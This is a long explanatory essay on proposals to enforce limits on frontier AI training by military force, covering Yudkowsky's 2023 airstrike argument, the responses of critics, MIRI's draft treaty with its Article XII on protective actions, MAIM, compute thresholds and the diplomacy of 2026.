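# Armed enforcement and preventive force under a global AI regime

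## What does armed enforcement of AI limits mean?

Armed enforcement of AI limits is the use or threat of military force to make a state or company obey a limit on AI development. The limit is usually a cap on training frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The worry behind it is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task and that its makers might fail to control.

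Most enforcement of such a limit would not involve soldiers. A government can use courts and police against a company. US Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, wants Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, his bill would let the government break up companies that violate the ban and imprison their executives for decades. Military force becomes a question when a government will not stop a project on its territory or is running the project itself.

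The idea of enforcing AI limits with armed force drew wide attention in 2023, when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In November 2025, the institute he co-founded, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a draft treaty under which member states could attack facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies instead on rival powers threatening to sabotage each other's projects, a condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

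### Why proposals target data centers

Developers train a model by using computers to adjust billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Most proposals limit training compute because developers can estimate it in advance and it roughly tracks how capable the finished model will be. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft treaty would have inspectors monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and member states prohibit any run above 10²⁴. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, which is over ten times the proposed limit.

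An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip specialized for AI. The unit lets an inspector add up chips of different makes. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. The MIRI draft would bring clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents under supervision. Sixteen H100s are about what a well-funded university lab owns, and MIRI puts their 2025 price at roughly $500,000. At that 40 percent rate, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who wants to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would need about 32,000 H100s.

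Thirty-two thousand chips are hard to hide. Each one, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws somewhat more electricity than an average American home, so the site needs as much power as a fair-sized town. It also needs a grid connection, cooling plant and a very large building, none of which can be moved to avoid an inspector or a satellite. The chips can be traced even before they arrive, because only a few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, whose scarcity gave governments something physical to control in the nuclear age.

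The comparison has limits. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. MIRI accepts this, and its draft would also restrict research, including research into training a model across many scattered sites. Military strikes cannot destroy an algorithm, and destroying a data center does not eliminate a finished model that someone has already copied elsewhere. Force is most useful, if it is useful at all, while a large training run is still under way at a site known to outsiders.

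### The usual order of measures

Proposals for enforcement generally run from the mildest measure to the most violent:

1. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit declared sites, count chips and check what the chips are doing. The MIRI draft also provides for challenge inspections, which a member can request at short notice when it suspects another.
2. **Sanctions.** States restrict trade, freeze assets or refuse visas. With so few companies able to make advanced chips, refusing to sell them is probably the sanction that hurts most.
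3. **Seizure of chips.** Authorities confiscate hardware, or the offender has to give it up.
4. **Cyber sabotage.** Attackers corrupt a training run or disable equipment through the network, often without admitting it.
5. **Military strike.** Missiles, aircraft or commandos damage the chips, the building or its power supply.

The steps on this list escalate less evenly than they appear to. Inspection depends on consent, so it works on members of a treaty but hardly at all on states that have not joined. For those, other states must rely on their intelligence services. Seizure is simple when a government takes chips from a company at home or customs officers stop a shipment. But taking chips out of an unwilling country means sending armed people there, which makes this middle step about as warlike as the last one.

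The other difficulty is that sanctions often take years to change a government's mind, if they ever do, while the run in the example above is over in three months. Anyone who takes the danger seriously will therefore feel pressure to skip steps. The MIRI draft requires states to exhaust the alternatives before using force, except in emergencies. Whoever decides what counts as an emergency would therefore have much of the control over when states can skip those alternatives.

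### Who decides and who attacks

Three arrangements are possible, and they differ mainly in who judges that a state has broken the limit and who controls the weapons.

An international agency with a standing force would have troops and weapons under its permanent command. It could act on its own finding that a state had cheated, without asking governments for soldiers each time. That independence is the appeal of such a force and also the obvious reason to fear it, since governments would have to control a new military power they had created.

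Under delegated enforcement, an international body authorizes or recommends force and member states carry it out. The United Nations Security Council, for example, can authorize military action, but states supply the forces. Under the MIRI draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China could recommend action against a violator. Individual states would take that action, and the council would review whether a cyber or military attack had been necessary and proportionate. The weakness is that states may decline to act, or may claim the council's authority while acting for their own reasons.

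A further problem with delegation through the Security Council is that any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. MIRI notes that the United States and China lead the world in AI by a substantial margin. The two countries where a forbidden training run is most likely to happen could therefore each block the council from acting against it.

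Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no central authority enforces the limits. Each great power watches the others and threatens to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, by means that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. A state can act without winning a vote, but the state that judges the violation also carries out the attack, and it is a competitor of the accused. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position, with or without an agreement. If they are right, force remains possible without a treaty, and the decision to use it falls to whichever rival is most alarmed.

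### Two legal questions that people confuse

One body of law governs whether a state may use force at all. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. The two recognized exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense against an armed attack.

The old dispute over how early a state may use force in self-defense depends on the distinction between pre-emptive and preventive force, which is also important for AI. Pre-emptive force is force against an attack believed to be imminent, such as bombing missiles that an enemy is fueling for launch. Preventive force is force against a danger that is expected but not imminent. Lawyers disagree about whether pre-emptive force is legal, and they are much more hostile to preventive force because almost any growing rival could count as a future danger.

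A strike on a training run would nearly always be preventive. The run is not an attack, and the harm, if it came, would come later and might come by accident. Writers on AI do not keep the words apart consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of "preventive sabotage", which is accurate. MIRI writes that states may be moved to act "preemptively" against others who try to build superintelligence, and in the legal vocabulary that is mostly the wrong word. The slip makes the case sound easier than it is. (An advocate could reply that a project days away from an uncontrollable system is an imminent danger. That would need an argument about how anyone could know the date.)

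The law of war, a separate body of law, governs what a state may attack once fighting has begun. Attackers may aim only at military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. These rules bind both sides, regardless of who started the war or why.

Whether a state may lawfully use force and whether it may lawfully strike a particular target are questions that can have different answers. Suppose the Security Council authorized force against a country that was training a forbidden model. A commander who then bombed a data center that held only hospital records would still violate the law of war. A state that launches an illegal war, on the other hand, does not break the law of war when it bombs its enemy's tank depot. The mismatch is worse than usual with AI because a commercial laboratory could be running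 the most dangerous project in the world and contributing nothing to any army, so showing that a project is dangerous does not show that its data center is a lawful target.

### International agreements at the end of 2026

No treaty limits frontier training. The United States has a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it gives no one the legal power to make a company comply.

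At their September summit, US President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to continue discussing advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two powers to discuss comprehensive governance. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, said that before the channel can work, each government must make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on how bad an incident has to be before one tells the other. In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

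None of this restricts what either country may train, and President Trump has said he does not want such restrictions. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi met him the same day and called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

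Governments already control access to chips, but for purposes other than enforcing AI limits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over China's objections. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains that the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, had signed on 15 November. These tools resemble those an AI treaty would need, but the United States is using its chip controls to stay ahead of China, whereas a treaty would need China's help to run them.

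Pressure for something stronger has still grown. In September seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause with China, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). On 30 November the AI company Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its competitor OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* also reports that OpenAI said an earlier pause of its own had hurt it competitively, and that it called for common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones. That risk leads people to ask for enforcement. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister urged the European Union to initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which cites a Politico story.

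The most concrete diplomatic plan is British. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the United Kingdom's 2027 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. It includes no cap on training and no penalty for states that refuse. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the compact will take and that Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move at the G20 meeting in Miami in December. He hopes to secure agreement at the leaders' summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* says is due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He will need the support of both the United States and China.

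## What was proposed in 2023, and how did critics respond?

The public argument about bombing data centers began as a complaint that a much milder proposal was too weak. In an open letter released on 29 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Data Center Dynamics reported that two leading AI researchers, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, also signed.

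Yudkowsky did not. In an article for *Time* that week, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", he granted that the pause would be a marginal improvement but thought it far too little. People in the industry knew who he was. A month earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had credited him with getting many of them interested in human-level AI and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. (Yudkowsky says he cried all night when the company was founded.)

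### The measures in the *Time* article

Yudkowsky asked governments to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Stop all new large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for governments or militaries.
2. Shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI.
3. Cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap as algorithms improve.
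4. Make immediate agreements with other countries so that the banned work does not move abroad.
5. Track every GPU sold.
6. If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."
7. Tell other governments openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

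He might have allowed one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, with no text from the internet, but he would have dropped it at the first sign of trouble. He also wrote that if the United States went first, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

The airstrike takes up one clause of an article that is mostly about why the danger is real. Yudkowsky named no body to judge whether a country had crossed the line, gave no figure for the cap, and described no steps between the intelligence report and the airstrike. His defenders reasonably assumed that diplomacy and economic sanctions would come first, but that is not in the article. One reader took "rogue" to mean a terrorist cell or a company acting without its government's consent, though the sentence is plainly about a country.

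### The argument behind the airstrike

Set out as premises, the case for the strike runs like this:

1. If anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth dies.
2. Nobody will learn to build one safely in time. Yudkowsky guessed that the work could take 30 years or more, and the first real failure would leave no one alive to learn from it.
3. One builder is enough, so a moratorium fails if a single capable country ignores it.
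4. Some country may hold out against every kind of pressure short of force.
5. A strike would stop that country's project.
6. Extinction is worse than a nuclear war, which would leave survivors.

It follows that other states should strike the holdout, even one that might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky argued mainly that AI is dangerous. His case for an airstrike also assumes that peaceful pressure would fail and that bombing would work, but he hardly discussed either. Someone can therefore agree with him entirely about the danger and still reject the airstrike.

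### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Many readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied on Twitter that every law ultimately rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and guards may shoot those who try to escape. He wrote that a treaty that works may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit such consequences in his writing, so that opponents could honestly argue that the treaty did not justify them. But he thought lawful force differed from private violence, and that the difference mattered even though lawful force is sometimes wrong.

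Yudkowsky (2026) states the difference more exactly in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he writes that he wants force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." A government that knows what would trigger force can avoid it, while the victim of a lone attacker has no such choice.

He also denied proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first. His coalition would bomb the site with conventional weapons, even if the owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The nuclear risk he had written about was retaliation by the other side. The article's wording supports him, though a hurried reader could easily misunderstand it because the same sentence puts preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

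Yudkowsky also argued that states willing to attack a GPU cluster should say so well in advance. He imagined the United Kingdom, the United States and China coming to believe that large clusters could kill everyone, while Russia builds one and promises nuclear retaliation if anyone attacks it. The allies would attack anyway, because they would expect to die otherwise. If Russia assumed that they would back down, both sides would enter a war that neither wanted. He noted that this holds even if the allies are wrong about AI. He also claimed that both world wars started through this kind of unclarity, which is too simple. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Germany still invaded that September. To work, a threat must also be believed, and it is hard to believe that a country would risk nuclear war over a data center.

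Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He called it a horrible last resort and said he expected everyone to die. He claimed only that a coalition of nuclear powers could carry it out if it chose to, without waiting for every country to sign.

### The first reactions

The article came up at a White House press briefing within a day or so of its publication. According to the White House transcript of the briefing on 30 March 2023, a reporter asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, referred him to principles the administration had published the previous October and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. He then read out Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and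 she thanked him for the drama. Neither of them mentioned airstrikes, so the exchange does not show what the administration thought about them. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter as its correspondent Peter Doocy and adds that the National Security Council had not commented more than 24 hours later.

The longest arguments took place among effective altruists, whose movement tries to find ways to do the most good and had worried about AI for years. Some praised Yudkowsky for describing frankly what it would mean to treat AI like nuclear weapons. Others feared that he would make the movement lose credibility with people who might have helped. One member showed the article to four friends with no connection to AI, too few to indicate wider public opinion. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but still thought developers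 should slow down drastically, and another found the piece overwrought.

### Nuclear war over a disputed risk

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear weapons, a reading he rejects. Vice's stronger criticism, which does not depend on that mistake, is that if China bombed a data center in San Antonio, or the United States bombed one in China, the attack would start a war between nuclear powers, whatever kind of bomb was used.

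An effective altruist critic argued that a threat to bomb data centers would fail before anyone carried it out. In the critic's example, Xi Jinping gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb the data centers of Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance of compliance below 1 percent, because the US government would suspect a bluff and would expect further ultimatums if it gave in. It would probably speed up its AI research in the hope of finding a defense, care less about safety, and move its computers out of reach of bombs. At the deadline, China could back down and look foolish, or attack and perhaps start a nuclear war. Either way, the danger from AI would be at least as great as before.

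Under Yudkowsky's plan, unlike in this story, the countries making the threat would already have shut down their own clusters, so the holdout would face a rule that they had accepted for themselves. A coalition can also offer inducements that a lone rival cannot. These differences should raise the chance of compliance, perhaps by a lot for a country that depends on the coalition for chips and trade, but by much less for a nuclear power that distrusts the coalition. The critic anticipated this, arguing that once a nuclear-armed state refuses both to sign and to negotiate, the coalition is back to issuing an ultimatum.

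Defenders also argued that governments already accept a slightly higher risk of nuclear war for other goals, as Western governments arguably did when they armed Ukraine. This is fair in principle, but the comparison is weak because those governments took care not to bomb Russia themselves.

The critic had two further objections, and I find no adequate reply to either in the debate of 2023.

The critic argued that a world frightened enough of AI to risk nuclear war would have many other things to try first. It could cut a holdout off from chips, trade and the internet, and it could spend trillions on making AI safe, which ought to lower the danger that justified the bombing. Yudkowsky's estimate that the safety work would take 30 years or more is a partial answer, since money may not speed it up much. The critic also worried about false intelligence. An AI or a human forger that wanted a nuclear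 war would only need to convince the coalition, falsely, that Russia was hiding clusters, much as governments convinced themselves in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

### Countries that never agreed

Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance promising to strike a state outside the treaty would be extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. One reader, who thought Israel had been right to attack, replied that no treaty had authorized the strike and that it broke international law. The strike is therefore a precedent for a state acting alone. The reader added that governments that feared the spread of nuclear weapons never signed a treaty to bomb anyone with a suspicious reactor.

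The objection also has a moral form. Suppose Uganda builds an AI to find a cure for a disease that is killing its people. Other countries order it to stop, under a treaty it never signed, and bomb it when it refuses. Most people would call that wrong, even if those countries offered compensation. But if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, the Ugandan project would also kill everyone in Kenya and Peru, who never consented to it either. Consent therefore cannot settle the matter alone, and how much it should count depends on how likely the project is to hurt anyone outside Uganda.

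### Whether talk of airstrikes encourages private violence

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described the fear of AI as an apocalypse cult in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) and said that cults have trouble stopping short of violence and death. He linked to Yudkowsky's *Time* article as an example of the "extreme restrictions" that believers wanted. He also listed "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among their remedies, though Yudkowsky never proposed such strikes.

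Some effective altruists had the same fear but expressed it without contempt. One predicted that if people kept hearing that AI would certainly kill them, somebody would attack a GPU cluster or the people who work on AI. Others replied that nearly any serious political complaint puts someone at greater risk, and that people still have to be able to discuss the problem. Yudkowsky thought the critics might be making things worse themselves, because if they taught the public that a treaty and a bombing are both just "violence", an unstable person might conclude that the two were equally acceptable.

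His 2026 essay adds a practical argument. According to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that reads such essays aloud, shutting down one company, one researcher or one country's data center would not change where AI is heading. This gives someone who shares his view a good reason not to attack a laboratory. It also weakens the case for the airstrike, which would destroy one data center and so makes sense only if a global ban is already working everywhere else.

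Not everyone agrees that government force, unlike private force, is lawful and predictable. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I to defend norms that the king was breaking. On this view, a state that escapes accountability can be as erratic as a private attacker. The commenter has a point about states, but it hardly supports someone planning to burn down a laboratory, since that person isn't accountable to anyone either.

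### Whether AI would kill everyone

Andreessen considers the idea a category error. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that, like a toaster, it has no goals. He asks what test could show the prediction is false, and complains that the only answer is that he can't prove it won't happen.

Andreessen's demand for a test is reasonable, but no one can run the decisive one, because a positive result would kill the experimenters. Researchers can test parts of the claim, such as whether training gives systems the aims their makers intended. His comparison of AI to a toaster does not settle much, because a system that plans effectively toward a harmful result is dangerous whether or not it "wants" anything. Andreessen also answers a weaker argument than the one in *Time*. He presents his opponents as arguing that catastrophe is possible and that precaution therefore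 requires force, but Yudkowsky said that catastrophe was the obvious thing to expect. The scholar Alan Jacobs makes a related complaint in his notes on Andreessen, saying that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky as a typical critic of AI when he is about as extreme as they get.

None of this shows that Yudkowsky is right. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged that the book's central thesis "remains unproven". A government that risked nuclear war on these grounds would be acting on a prediction that informed people dispute.

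### If the premise is true, or 10 percent likely

If the holdout's project really would kill everyone, it would matter little morally, against eight billion deaths, that the holdout never signed a treaty. The objection to private violence would still hold, because a lone attacker could not stop AI and would discredit the people trying to negotiate a ban. Force by a coalition could be justified, but it could still fail. A government that believed the danger was real would have every reason to stop its own project, so the coalition's ultimatum would mostly threaten governments that did not believe it and would suspect a trick to keep them weak.

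Effective altruists disagreed about what follows if the risk is smaller. Some thought that even a 10 or 20 percent risk would justify a response on roughly this scale, while another called the plan insane at any risk below 20 percent. A simple calculation helps show where they disagree. Let *p* be the chance that the project kills everyone, *s* the share of that danger that a strike removes, *n* the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *D* the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. Ignoring deaths from the strike itself, the strike does more good than harm if *p* × *s* is greater than *n* × *D*. The highest tolerable chance of nuclear war is therefore *p* × *s* / *D*. The values below are invented to show how this limit changes.

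| Chance the project kills everyone | Share of the danger a strike removes | Nuclear war compared with extinction | Highest tolerable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | Half as bad | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | Half as bad | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | Half as bad | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | Half as bad | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | One hundredth as bad | 100% |

Someone who counts only people alive today and expects a nuclear war to kill half of them would rate it roughly "half as bad" as extinction. On that view, a 10 percent risk from AI does not come close to justifying an attack on China or the United States unless the strike is very effective and the chance of nuclear war very low. The last row gives a completely different answer with the same facts about AI. It reflects the view that extinction is vastly worse because it also prevents every future generation, whereas survivors of a nuclear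 war could rebuild. Much of the disagreement over the 10 percent case is about how much worse extinction would be than nuclear war.

Against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, *n* may be close to zero, so the coalition could justify a strike under this calculation even if the project had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The objection about consent is strongest here, because nine times out of ten the coalition would be bombing a project that was never going to kill everyone. The calculation also leads to selective enforceability, meaning that states can use force to uphold a rule against weak countries but not against great powers. The coalition could justify bombing Uganda but would hesitate over China, which is much more likely to build the dangerous system.

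## How would a draft treaty authorize attacks on AI facilities?

Yudkowsky's *Time* article did not explain who would judge that a country had crossed the line, or what other states had to try before bombing it. His institute, MIRI, addressed both questions in a 2025 draft treaty, which it has published in two versions. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares. MIRI's governance team revised it that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In both versions, Article XII, "Protective Actions", covers the use of force in nearly the same words. The main difference is who sits on the council that supervises the treaty.

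Similar treaties often leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues stated it because, like Yudkowsky, they think a threat deters better when governments know about it in advance. Writing it down also let them attach conditions to it. Those conditions are a first attempt. The book's draft cautions that it was written by people who are not policymakers and do not know international law well. Its Article XII gives a decision to a body called "AIAI", although the agency is called ISIA, for International Superintelligence Agency, everywhere else.

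### The conditions in Article XII

A member state may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other group is trying to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or intends to do so imminently. The target need not be a member. Neither draft defines credible evidence or names anyone who must examine it first, so the attacking state decides for itself whether its evidence is sufficient. Article XII bases this permission on the right of self-defense, a justification many lawyers would dispute.

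Under Article II, a developer that breaks the training limits without authorization counts as aiming at superintelligence, so an attacker would not have to prove what the developer was trying to build. A company that secretly trained a very large translation model would qualify. The presumption is understandable, since outsiders cannot know a developer's intentions, but it makes the condition for an attack much easier to meet. It does not extend to banned research, so a state that wanted to attack a small laboratory working on better algorithms would need some evidence of what the work was for.

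Force is supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Article XII sets no order for these measures and no minimum period for trying them, and it waives them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The second category is broader than the first and covers almost any training run, because a run gets closer to completion every day.

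Article XII's permitted means include sabotage through computer networks, seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware and the facilities that directly support it. These examples all target equipment, but the list is only illustrative, and the article has no specific rule on deliberately targeting engineers. It does impose a general duty to minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives commanders a lot of discretion. The limits on the attacker's aims are firmer. A state may not use Article XII as a pretext for taking territory, overthrowing a government, extracting resources or pursuing wider military goals. It may not occupy the country permanently, though it could apparently do so temporarily.

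The attacker must also publish a statement that gives its reasons, identifies the activities and equipment it is attacking, and sets out the conditions under which it will stop. It may delay publication until security permits. The delay could be very long for cyber sabotage, which works best while the victim still blames faulty equipment.

An attack must end as soon as the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. An attacker should therefore not be able to continue after the target has complied. In the November version, however, each council member can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body, so the United States or China could probably block the certificate that would end its own attack.

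The promise not to retaliate may be the hardest one in the treaty to keep. Members, including any member that is attacked, agree not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. A government whose data center had been attacked would have to accept that the evidence against it was credible and that the response was proportionate. If it disagrees, it can argue that the promise doesn't apply, because the promise covers only attacks that meet the treaty's conditions. The promise is therefore least useful when the two sides dispute the facts, as they would after a false accusation.

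If the council's review finds afterward that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, the council can use the same penalties as for forbidden AI work. It can impose extra monitoring, make the attacker give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or even recommend Protective Actions against the attacker, but the listed penalties do not include compensation for the victim.

### Who votes, and when

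A state may take Protective Actions without waiting for the council to recommend them. Both drafts say that "a State Party may undertake" these actions, so a single member could bomb a data center before any vote. The commentary in the November report confirms this reading. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for handling complaints, hoping that states will wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

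Neither draft gives the agency troops. Its divisions deal with chips, research controls, information, finance and law. In the November version, the members also do most of the spying and inspecting, because Scher and colleagues think that building an intelligence service of the necessary quality inside an international body would be unprecedented. This is a very loose form of delegated enforcement. The Security Council authorizes force for a particular crisis, whereas Article XII would give every member permission in advance, for cases that nobody has yet examined. The precedents in the November report, such as the US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, show that states sometimes attack dangerous programs, but none involves a treaty whose members had agreed beforehand that any one of them could.

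| | The book's draft | The November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Approving a surprise inspection | Majority | Both must agree |
| Finding that a state broke the treaty | Majority | Both must agree |
| Vote before a strike | None required | None required |
| Finding that a strike was unjustified | Majority | Both must agree |
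| Forces under the agency's command | None | None |

In the book's draft, the five permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto, so the ten elected members could order an inspection of an American or Russian site over the objections of all five. Those governments seem very unlikely to sign this. Scher and colleagues defend their smaller council by saying it reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and argue that fewer members can change the rules faster as the technology advances.

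### A hidden data center and a five-day deadline

Suppose a member of the treaty secretly runs 10,000 H100-equivalents. The November draft rates each at 990 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, the site performs 10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

Even if another member complains as soon as the run begins, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory and the council orders an inspection at once, the state has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

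| Time since the run began | Training compute | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 10²³ FLOP | Limit for further training of a model that existed before the treaty |
| 36 hours | 5 × 10²³ | The accused must acknowledge the complaint |
| 2.9 days | 10²⁴ | The run crosses the general ban |
| 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | The accused must explain itself |
| 6 days | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Inspectors enter, if the council acts at once |
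| 8.8 days | 3 × 10²⁴ | The run equals the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model |
| 29 days | 10²⁵ | The run reaches a level that about 30 models had passed by 2025 |
| 9 to 10 months | 10²⁶ | The run reaches ten times that level |

The accused could therefore break the ban two days before it owed anyone an explanation. The run could be faster still. Scher and colleagues assume in their estimates that a developer uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100, and keeps the chips 50 percent busy. On those assumptions the site passes 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, before the accused has to acknowledge the complaint. Starting from an existing model would also save time. The November report counts between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download and modify many of them. The treaty therefore sets a lower limit for further training of existing models,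 and this site would reach that limit during its first day.

The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold is precautionary. Developers crossed it many times before 2026 without causing human extinction. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous, partly to allow for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Without an effective ban on research, two years of progress at that rate would let a 10²⁴ FLOP training run produce a model as capable as one that previously required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

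Whether the complaint procedure is too slow depends on how much compute makes AI dangerous, which nobody knows. If the danger starts near 10²⁶ FLOP, diplomats have most of a year to deal with this site, and a state that bombed it in the first week could hardly claim that time had run out. If it starts at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they have nine days. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog. The comparison explains the early ban, but a nervous government could also use it to justify an early strike.

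A later draft could reduce this problem by reserving the emergency exception for runs above a higher threshold, say 10²⁵ FLOP. The attacker would then have to estimate how much compute a hidden run had used, and from outside it might know only the site's power supply and roughly when the power came on. Even a rough estimate would be a more useful standard than "time-sensitive".

The treaty is somewhat easier to enforce because smaller sites, which are easier to hide, also take longer to train a model. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is why the example uses that number, but they are unsure about sites of 1,000. A site of 1,000 would need 29 days to cross the ban's threshold and more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A state could shorten those times by linking several sites together.

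Some of the time pressure comes from the drafters' deliberate choice to let the world keep its existing chips, under supervision, so that people could go on using today's AI. A state that broke out of the agreement would then already have much of what it needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the chips and the supply chain that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. This would give other states far more time to try sanctions, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

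### If the violator sits on the council

Suppose the hidden site is American and the November draft is in force. China complains, gets no satisfactory answer and asks for an inspection. The United States refuses consent, so no inspection takes place. It can also block a finding that it broke the treaty, a call for sanctions and a recommendation of Protective Actions.

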